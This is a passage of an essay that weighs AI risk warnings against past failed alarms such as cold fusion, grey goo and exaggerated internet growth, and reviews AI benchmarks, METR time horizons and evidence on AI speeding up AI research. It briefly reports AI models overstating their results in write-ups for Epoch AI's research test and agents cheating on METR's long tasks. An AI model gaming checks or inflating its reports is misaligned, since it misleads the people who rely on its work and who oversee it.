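For most warnings, a researcher could in principle measure these ratios as Mazur did, by counting how often each feature appears among past alarms that proved true and among those that proved false. No extinction warning has ever come true, so nobody can know what share of true ones came from practitioners or concerned a product with large sales. The closest substitute is to calculate the ratios from smaller disasters, such as thalidomide or leaded petrol, and assume that they also hold for larger ones. That assumption may be reasonable for practitioners'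 alarm, since expertise about a hazard should help people judge it at any scale, but no historical record can test it.

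## Whether the capability exists and outsiders can measure it

Defenders of the AI warnings usually begin with the fact that AI works. To see how far this sets AI apart from technologies that disappointed people, one can ask of each whether the effect exists, whether people with no stake in it can reproduce it, and whether it does anything useful outside the laboratory. Cold fusion failed the first test. Nobody ever built the machine at the centre of the nanotechnology scare, so there was nothing to test.

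### A jar, two electrodes and a battery

The chemists Fleischmann and Pons passed an electric current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form whose nucleus holds a neutron as well as a proton. One electrode was palladium, a metal that readily absorbs hydrogen. Most of the time the cell gave off as much energy as it took in, but in some runs its temperature rose suddenly from about 30°C to about 50°C and stayed there for two days, with no change in the power supply. They took this extra heat as a sign that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

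Physicists had reason to doubt this, because nuclei repel each other and normally fuse only at temperatures of millions of degrees. But the equipment was so simple that other laboratories could try the experiment within hours of the announcement. The US Secretary of Energy asked for an assessment, and the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on such experiments by that November.

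Small amounts of extra heat are hard to measure, so the panel gave most weight to the other products of fusion. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they almost always produce either helium and a neutron or tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) and a proton, with about equal probability. A cell giving off one watt of fusion heat, about the most anyone reported, would make roughly a trillion atoms of helium or tritium every second, and instruments can detect far smaller amounts. Fleischmann and Pons had reported neutrons, but a billion times too few to account for their heat. Researchers who tested used electrodes for helium reported none. The panel knew of no experiment in which the heat matched the fusion products.

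Some laboratories at first thought they had confirmed the claim. On 10 April, less than three weeks after the announcement, a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons. The Georgia group withdrew its result three days later, after finding that its detectors gave false readings when warm. A Stanford group's supporting evidence turned out to be a difference of one degree, which ordinary chemistry could explain. At a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the original claim dead. A few quick confirmations are weak evidence when the people making them have not had time to check their instruments.

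The Energy Research Advisory Board found the evidence for cold fusion unpersuasive but did not call cold fusion disproved. Even cold fusion's strongest supporters admitted that the experiments worked only some of the time, for unknown reasons, which let them blame any failure on this inconsistency. The panel recommended against any special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments.

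A generation later, Matthew Trevithick of Google suspected that technical problems might explain the early failures to reproduce cold fusion, and in 2015 he began to assemble a team of about 30 researchers with $10 million of the company's money. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) describes their experiments. Proponents had long claimed that fusion starts once palladium holds 0.875 hydrogen atoms per metal atom, compared with the usual 0.7 or so. The team got past that threshold only twice in several dozen tests. They also heated 420 samples of nickel powder in hydrogen, following Italian reports of excess energy, and found none. Colleagues in California repeated an experiment from the 1990s for weeks at a time without detecting any extra tritium. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported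 that the programme had yet to find any evidence of the effect.

They left the question open, and so have others. In February 2023 a US government agency gave another $10 million to eight projects to determine whether such reactions have any future as an energy source, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). Berlinguette's group later produced fusion in palladium by firing deuterium ions into it. Using electrolysis to load the metal with more deuterium raised the number of fusion events by 15 percent, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025). But physicists have known since 1934 that bombardment causes fusion, and the apparatus produces less than a ten-billionth of the energy it uses.

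In 37 years, no believer in cold fusion has written instructions that an outsider can follow to produce the claimed heat, though believers can still say that nobody has ruled cold fusion out.

### The assembler

Unlike Fleischmann and Pons, who claimed a result they had already achieved, Drexler predicted that someone would eventually be able to build a nanotechnology machine called the *assembler*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) defines assemblers as devices that can position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions in almost any environment. Drexler expected them to build nearly anything cleanly and exactly, including more assemblers.

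Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear of grey goo to a wide public. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*, warned that a simple laboratory accident with self-copying machines could destroy the biosphere. Joy was an accomplished engineer who had helped write one of the main versions of the Unix operating system. Around 1990, conversations with physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist friend told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical, and he concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

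That timing claim proved wrong when its deadline passed in 2020. Joy took progress on one capability as evidence that a related one was close. His physicist friend's news, however accurate, didn't support that inference, because a molecule that works as a switch can't pick up other molecules and build things with them.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. He argued that an assembler would have to hold every atom taking part in a chemical reaction to control it, and that its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

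In the exchange that Baum introduced, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out chemistry in living cells, work without them, and that an assembler would likewise bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, so a machine that used them could make only things that survive in water, which would rule out silicon crystals, steel and aluminium. If Drexler had in mind an equivalent that worked without water, Smalley asked him to explain this new chemistry.

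Drexler then described a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning arms. He argued that holding molecules in place would bring the right ones together and keep the wrong ones apart, preventing most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought this was a pretend world in which atoms go wherever a computer program sends them. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one and that very few reactions would work reliably.

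Neither Drexler nor Smalley could run an experiment to settle their dispute. Drexler relied on calculations, and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how reactions go wrong. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) considered whether the proposed manufacturing systems were feasible. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast they would run or how many errors they would make, and it favoured paying for experimental demonstrations. Because the systems existed only as designs, a careful review probably could not have concluded much more.

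By then Drexler himself had given up the most frightening part of the story. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines and that simpler systems would be more efficient. Runaway replicators remained possible in principle, but nobody had a reason to build them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that the scare had distracted people from serious questions about the technology. Meanwhile, "nanotechnology" had come to include coatings, powders and computer chips, and market forecasters counted these when they promised a trillion-dollar industry.

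Two 2026 papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, show how far the original idea has come. Both use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses single atoms through a tiny electric current. The researchers coat a silicon surface with tall molecules that serve as tools. They then lower a flat silicon chip onto one of these molecules so that a chemical bond forms, and pull the chip away. Depending on which bond breaks, the tool leaves its carbon on the chip or pulls a silicon atom off it.

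Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites at four degrees above absolute zero. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). They also lengthened some pairs into chains of four atoms, and their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon, where a similar tool left its carbon behind only about half the time. After they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials that used the standard approach, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero.

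These results count against Smalley's doubt that anyone could do precise chemistry by pushing molecules together in a vacuum. They also suggest he was right that few reactions would work this way, since very few have so far. A team of dozens, working near absolute zero, has reached 18 atoms, whereas Drexler's 1992 design for one manipulator arm had around four million.

### What the AI tests ask

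Skeptics have also made claims about AI's capabilities, mostly negative ones, and these can be checked like anyone else's. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that those based on the forecaster's feelings about AI had done very badly. Many people dislike AI, which she thinks is reasonable, but then assume that it must be incompetent or useless, which doesn't follow.

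Researchers measure AI mostly with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems. One weakness is that the answers may have been in a system's training data. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to avoid this problem. The test consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. General knowledge helps little. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that the leading AI models scored below 1 percent.

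In November 2026 the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard one, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores shows that a score depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. Both of Astra's scores were on games that had been nearly impossible for AI eight months before.

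*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that is closer to a job than solving small games is. It uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Agents get the same brief and files as the freelancer, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. Work that is nearly right gets no credit. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, and that the next best models in its comparison scored about 21 percent.

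The best system still fails at more than half of these jobs. Cold fusion also worked only some of the time, according to its supporters, but they could never say how often, and when other people tried it, the success rate was indistinguishable from zero. The 41 percent success rate here was measured on known projects, so a rival laboratory or a hostile critic can check it by paying for access to the model and running the projects again.

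Mathematics offers the clearest evidence, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how the machine found it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong under the username djbinder, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and then looked up which had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

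This count is persuasive because the problems were ranked by how much attention mathematicians had paid them, whether or not AI had solved them. A list of AI's successes compiled by someone looking for successes would be no better than a skeptic's list of failed alarms. The same analysis also tested the suspicion that AI merely searches for counterexamples, single cases that show a conjecture to be false. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

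AI systems are also widely used outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and Alphabet announced in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The companies count these users themselves, but the figures would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for use not to be widespread. By contrast, no one has ever powered an appliance with cold fusion. Still, popularity is weaker evidence of capability than the test results are, since millions of people buy homeopathic remedies that don't work. The user numbers matter mainly because so many people can notice when the systems fail and they keep using them anyway.

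### Do the scores carry over to useful work?

Few informed skeptics now deny any of this. Their stronger objection is that tests measure what is easy to test, and that AI may be less impressive at the work people want done. Programming is the best place to check, since AI is good at it and programmers leave detailed records.

Two studies from 2026 measured AI's effect on programming at different stages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30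 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Both can be right, because they measured different things. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade others to use it, so if AI speeds up only the writing, work piles up at the other stages. If the two percentages applied to the same programmers, each release would now take more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that extra activity may have made the software better, and some probably produced code that nobody needed.

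The firm's doubling of pull requests is also somewhat suspect because managers had demanded it, and developers can meet such a demand by splitting each pull request in half. The steady share of changes that were later undone is evidence that the extra work wasn't broken, but not that it was worth doing. The 30 percent figure is a better measure of usefulness. That effect is much smaller than the benchmarks would suggest, but large compared with that of most new tools.

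### Research without an answer key

A second set of results bears more directly on the AI that people fear. Several groups have tested whether AI systems can do AI research on their own, because systems that could do so might improve themselves quickly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method for AI models that worked as well as one human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are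 poor evidence about invention.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions then assessed the results and rejected both.

Systems that settle famous problems in mathematics do badly at open-ended research, and a likely explanation is that a mathematical problem comes with a precise statement of what would count as solving it. In open-ended research, an agent has to judge which idea is worth a month's work and whether a small improvement is real, with little reliable feedback on either. The inflated write-ups fit this explanation. They are also a good reason to have outsiders do the measuring, since cold fusion's early confirmations came from people who were too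 easily pleased with their own results.

These experiments are small and together cover only one training method and two research questions. The models in the first were no longer the newest by the time Epoch AI published. The experiments are too limited to show that AI can't do research, but they do show that, as of mid-2026, high scores on other tests had not come with this ability.

### Capability and adoption

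Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to putting numbers on extinction, make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the process by which people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve very fast while that process takes decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and even more slowly where mistakes can kill. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the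 cases in real hospitals and gave doctors a large number of false alerts.

They are also wary of exams as a measure of professional skill. In their view, GPT-4's high reported score on the American bar exam showed very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam leans on subject knowledge and lawyers spend most of their working day on other things. The Remote Labor Index partly addresses this complaint by using real commissions, but it leaves out the parts of a job that never reach a written brief, such as finding out what a confused client wants.

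They also give little weight to large numbers of users. They point to a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text and images, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. That survey is now old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it applies to any later figure, since even a billion people could use it too rarely to reorganise the economy.

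Someone can accept every test score and still expect offices and hospitals to change slowly, and the programming studies suggest that this is roughly what happens. Slow adoption is a strong reply to people who expect AI to transform the economy within a couple of years. It is a weaker reply to the claim that AI is dangerous, because a system could become dangerous without hospitals or law firms adopting it. A company can run its most capable system on its own computers the day training finishes. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even a capable system gets power over the world only as people hand it over. People who fear AI think that a capable enough system might take power without being given it.

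### The machine nobody has built

The comparison with cold fusion therefore fails on all three questions for today's AI. It could apply only to a future system, such as the superhuman AI that the danger claim is about. Nobody has built superhuman AI, so the danger claim resembles the claims about the assembler in 2003, when able people could argue from first principles but neither side had a machine to test.

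The history of the assembler also shows that real results in a related area are not enough to show that a predicted capability is close. In 1989 physicists at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, and other laboratories have moved atoms in similar ways since. Many saw this as the first step toward building things atom by atom. But it took until 2026 to bond 18 carbon atoms into a chosen pattern, and the assembler still exists only on paper. Someone who reasons from today's AI to superhuman AI could be making Joy's mistake.

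The one large difference is that current AI systems already do part of what the feared system would do, whereas no partly built assembler ever did part of an assembler's work. A laboratory that can place 18 atoms cannot use that ability to make a radio, but AI systems complete two in five of the freelance projects and have outpaced the whole mathematics profession on long-standing problems. More progress of the same kind may be enough to reach superhuman AI, while an assembler needed parts that nobody knew how to make. But the research experiments suggest that AI could still be missing something too. If a model matched Epoch AI's human researchers on a method it had never seen, that would be better evidence about the feared system than another perfect score on a set of puzzles.

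## Whether the growth trends are sound

More progress of the same kind might turn today's AI into the superhuman systems that people fear, so claims about that risk depend heavily on how fast AI is improving and whether the pace will last. People who expect such systems soon point to charts showing years of steep growth. Before relying on such a chart, it helps to know who took the measurements, what unit they used, how many years the data cover, and whether outsiders can see the data. The chart must also measure something tied to the predicted outcome, which people often forget to check.

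Telecommunications executives in the 1990s quoted a false growth rate for internet traffic. Ehrlich's population figures were accurate, but the mass famine he predicted from them did not happen.

### Internet traffic and the three-month doubling

In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found no hard data to support the claim, widely believed by the end of the 1990s, that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, made the claim in a book. James Crowe, head of the fibre-optic company Level 3, told financial analysts that it proved the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand.

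His check uses only multiplication. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, or almost 17-million-fold over the six years from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. The starting point was well documented, because a government agency had funded and measured the main American network until the end of 1994, when it carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had grown 17-million-fold and the world had 500 million internet users (a generous guess), each would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems that managed at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

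Internet traffic grew at the claimed rate only in 1995 and 1996, when it rose about a hundredfold. Before and after that, it roughly doubled each year. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko estimated that American networks carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000. That was 1,200 to 2,100 times as much as six years earlier, or about one ten-thousandth of the growth the claim implied.

The story came largely from UUNet, a leading internet carrier, where an executive said that network capacity had to grow eightfold every year. Odlyzko checked this claim by working backwards from 2001, when UUNet boasted of having enough of one kind of fast line to circle the Earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. Dividing by eight for each year back to the end of 1994 leaves about one mile, far too little for a national network. (His slide gives an eighth of a mile because it counts one year too many.)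 The chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, but statistics on the exchange's website showed a doubling time of about 230 days.

Many engineers knew that the claim about Internet traffic growth was false. In *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, Odlyzko asked members of a network engineers' mailing list what they had believed at the time. Newcomers at small firms, whose own traffic was growing very fast, had tended to take the claim seriously. Veterans at large carriers could tell it was wrong from the traffic they exchanged with UUNet, but they kept quiet. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and the claim was useful to anyone asking for a bigger budget.

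Odlyzko had seen this at AT&T, where he worked. Late in 2000, he met the managers of its internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. He convinced them that it only doubled. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so the company was gaining on its rivals, although it had thought it was losing ground. Many at the meeting still seemed disappointed.

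Companies laid far more fibre than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt. The mistake was to take a growth rate from two unusual years and keep quoting it after the data had changed. The episode doesn't show that exponential trends are suspect in themselves. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network grew by a steady 88 percent a year for almost five years, even when the network tripled the capacity of the line, so anyone who extended that trend would have made a good forecast.

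### Ehrlich's accurate figures

When Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, nobody seriously disputed the trend he started from. Governments had published census counts, and the world's population of about 3.5 billion was growing by around 2 percent a year, enough to double in about 35 years. Ehrlich did the same sort of calculation as Odlyzko. He worked out that if the doubling continued for 900 years, there would be about a hundred people for every square yard of the Earth's surface, so growth had to stop.

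Ehrlich was right that population growth would slow, but wrong about how. He expected death rates to rise, with hundreds of millions of people starving in the 1970s. Instead, birth rates fell, from about five children per woman then to a little over two now. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, also made harvests grow faster than the population. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people. The population still doubled from its 1968 level by 2011, only a few years later than the 1968 growth rate implied. The famine forecast also needed a trend for food production, but Ehrlich had only a belief that farmers could not keep up.

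The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would overcome scarcity, and in 1980 he bet Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, and Ehrlich would pay if it fell. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

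Simon was lucky with the dates of his bet with Ehrlich. In 2010, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for ten-year periods going back to 1900, and Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Metal prices swing so much that either man could easily have won a ten-year bet, so the result is weak evidence for Simon's worldview. The bet was also a poor test of Ehrlich's, because higher tungsten prices would not have shown that people were about to starve.

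### How METR measures progress

The most cited AI chart comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times paid professionals in software, machine learning and computer security as they do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each agent's results to find its *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing.

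An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish several times faster than people. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

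*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

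This trend is much sounder than the one for internet traffic. It covers seven years, and METR publishes its results and analysis code, so critics can rerun the analysis, and several have. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the variation in people's speed would make a horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the more serious problem that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

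The error bars are widest for the newest models, which matter most. In early 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR needed longer tasks because it had too few that the model couldn't do, and it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Agents also cheat, and on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16 percent of the runs that automatic marking had passed, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

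The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, so their progress in those years looks faster on the chart than it was. The later rise from half an hour to a week was on the harder part of the scale, so it isn't exaggerated in this way.

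Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of ability, the way a degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on a thermometer. A claim that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" may therefore describe the scale as much as the systems. He is right that a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show constant progress in some underlying quantity called intelligence. But someone who wants to know whether AI will soon do month-long programming tasks can measure tasks in hours without settling what intelligence is.

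The result also depends on how the models are allowed to work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that answer questions without first writing out any reasoning. Their time horizon was only about three minutes and had doubled about once a year. The questions were not METR's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the faster growth METR found comes from letting models write out their reasoning and use tools.

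METR found that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and METR points out that tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Likewise, no one could have told from 1960s population figures when the birth rate would fall.

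### Three years at different speeds

Small disagreements about the doubling time lead to large disagreements about the forecast when people extend the trend. The table starts from tasks that take a person one working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | Task length after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1,024-fold | About 20 working years |
| 4 months | 512-fold | About 10 working years |
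| 7 months | 35-fold | About 8 months |
| 12 months | 8-fold | About 2 months |

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, from all the data since 2019, implies AI that can handle a long project by late 2029, while its latest implies AI that can do half a career's work by then. Even a single estimate allows a wide range of growth. Metavert puts the doubling time since 2023, as measured before the November update, at 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158. Over three years, the ends of that interval give growth of about 1,480-fold and 120-fold.

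AI growth can be projected from the long record or from the faster recent one. Telecom investors faced the same choice and wrongly relied on the faster rate, which had lasted two years. AI's faster rate has lasted about three years and still holds in the newest data, so it is more likely to be the current trend, but that doesn't make it more likely to last another three years.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

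METR warns against reading its chart as a forecast of when AI will take over whole jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new hire would. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software can't score.

The November update tested some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, so the lack of quick feedback makes such judgement hard to train. The same lack of feedback probably hurt the agents in the open-ended research experiments.

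In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems. It is about five doublings, so at METR's latest rate ordinary work would reach any given point about a year and a half after METR's tidy tasks did. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, ordinary work will fall further behind. But four months at one company is a short record, and it deserves the same caution as four months of unusually fast growth would.

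### Epoch AI's index and the falling price

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is harder to inflate by training for one particular test. In December 2025, Epoch found that the best models' scores had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This agrees with METR's finding that progress has sped up. The agreement is some evidence that the finding is right, but both groups rely mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so both could miss the same weakness.

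Epoch's own staff have run into that weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index.

Epoch also estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas 13-fold a year would give less than 50-fold over the same period. The drop in the example is real but far steeper than average, so quoting it as the normal rate would repeat the mistake made with the internet.

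The price trend is good evidence that people will be able to use today's AI abilities on a huge scale. It is much weaker evidence that AI will gain new abilities, since a system that can't do a piece of research at 30 cents may still be unable to do it at a thousandth of the price.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Progress could outpace all these trends if AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, a loop that researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Many of the forecasts with the shortest timelines depend on it.

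Surveys of AI companies' staff are not a reliable measure of how much AI helps them. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI but believed that it had sped them up. METR began another experiment with newer tools but could not get reliable results, partly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. When Anthropic cited a survey of its staff in a risk report, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

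Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate what this means for research. Kwa (2026) concluded that AI coding tools had at least doubled the average researcher's output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That is a big assumption when AI writes the code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

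The most careful attempt to measure whether AI progress is speeding up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

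METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. This figure matters most for assessing recursive self-improvement, but it is also the least certain, because companies have also been adding staff and computing power. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

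No one else can check the guess either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. Odlyzko had a similar problem, because the best statistics on internet traffic were probably those that the US Department of Justice gathered for a merger case and never published. But outsiders have seen Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic didn't pay them, whereas nobody outside UUNet had checked its figures before the whole industry repeated them.

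Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its research. Decrypt reported that in October 2026 the company said AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. The company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed an unusually high score for its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

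Kavukcuoglu's claim and the October account are hard to reconcile. He may have been counting any help AI gives engineers, or something may have changed within weeks. The October account deserves more weight because it came with measurements. It also made the company sound less advanced, which makes it more believable, although a company facing calls for a slowdown has a reason to play down acceleration.

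### Forecasts that keep moving

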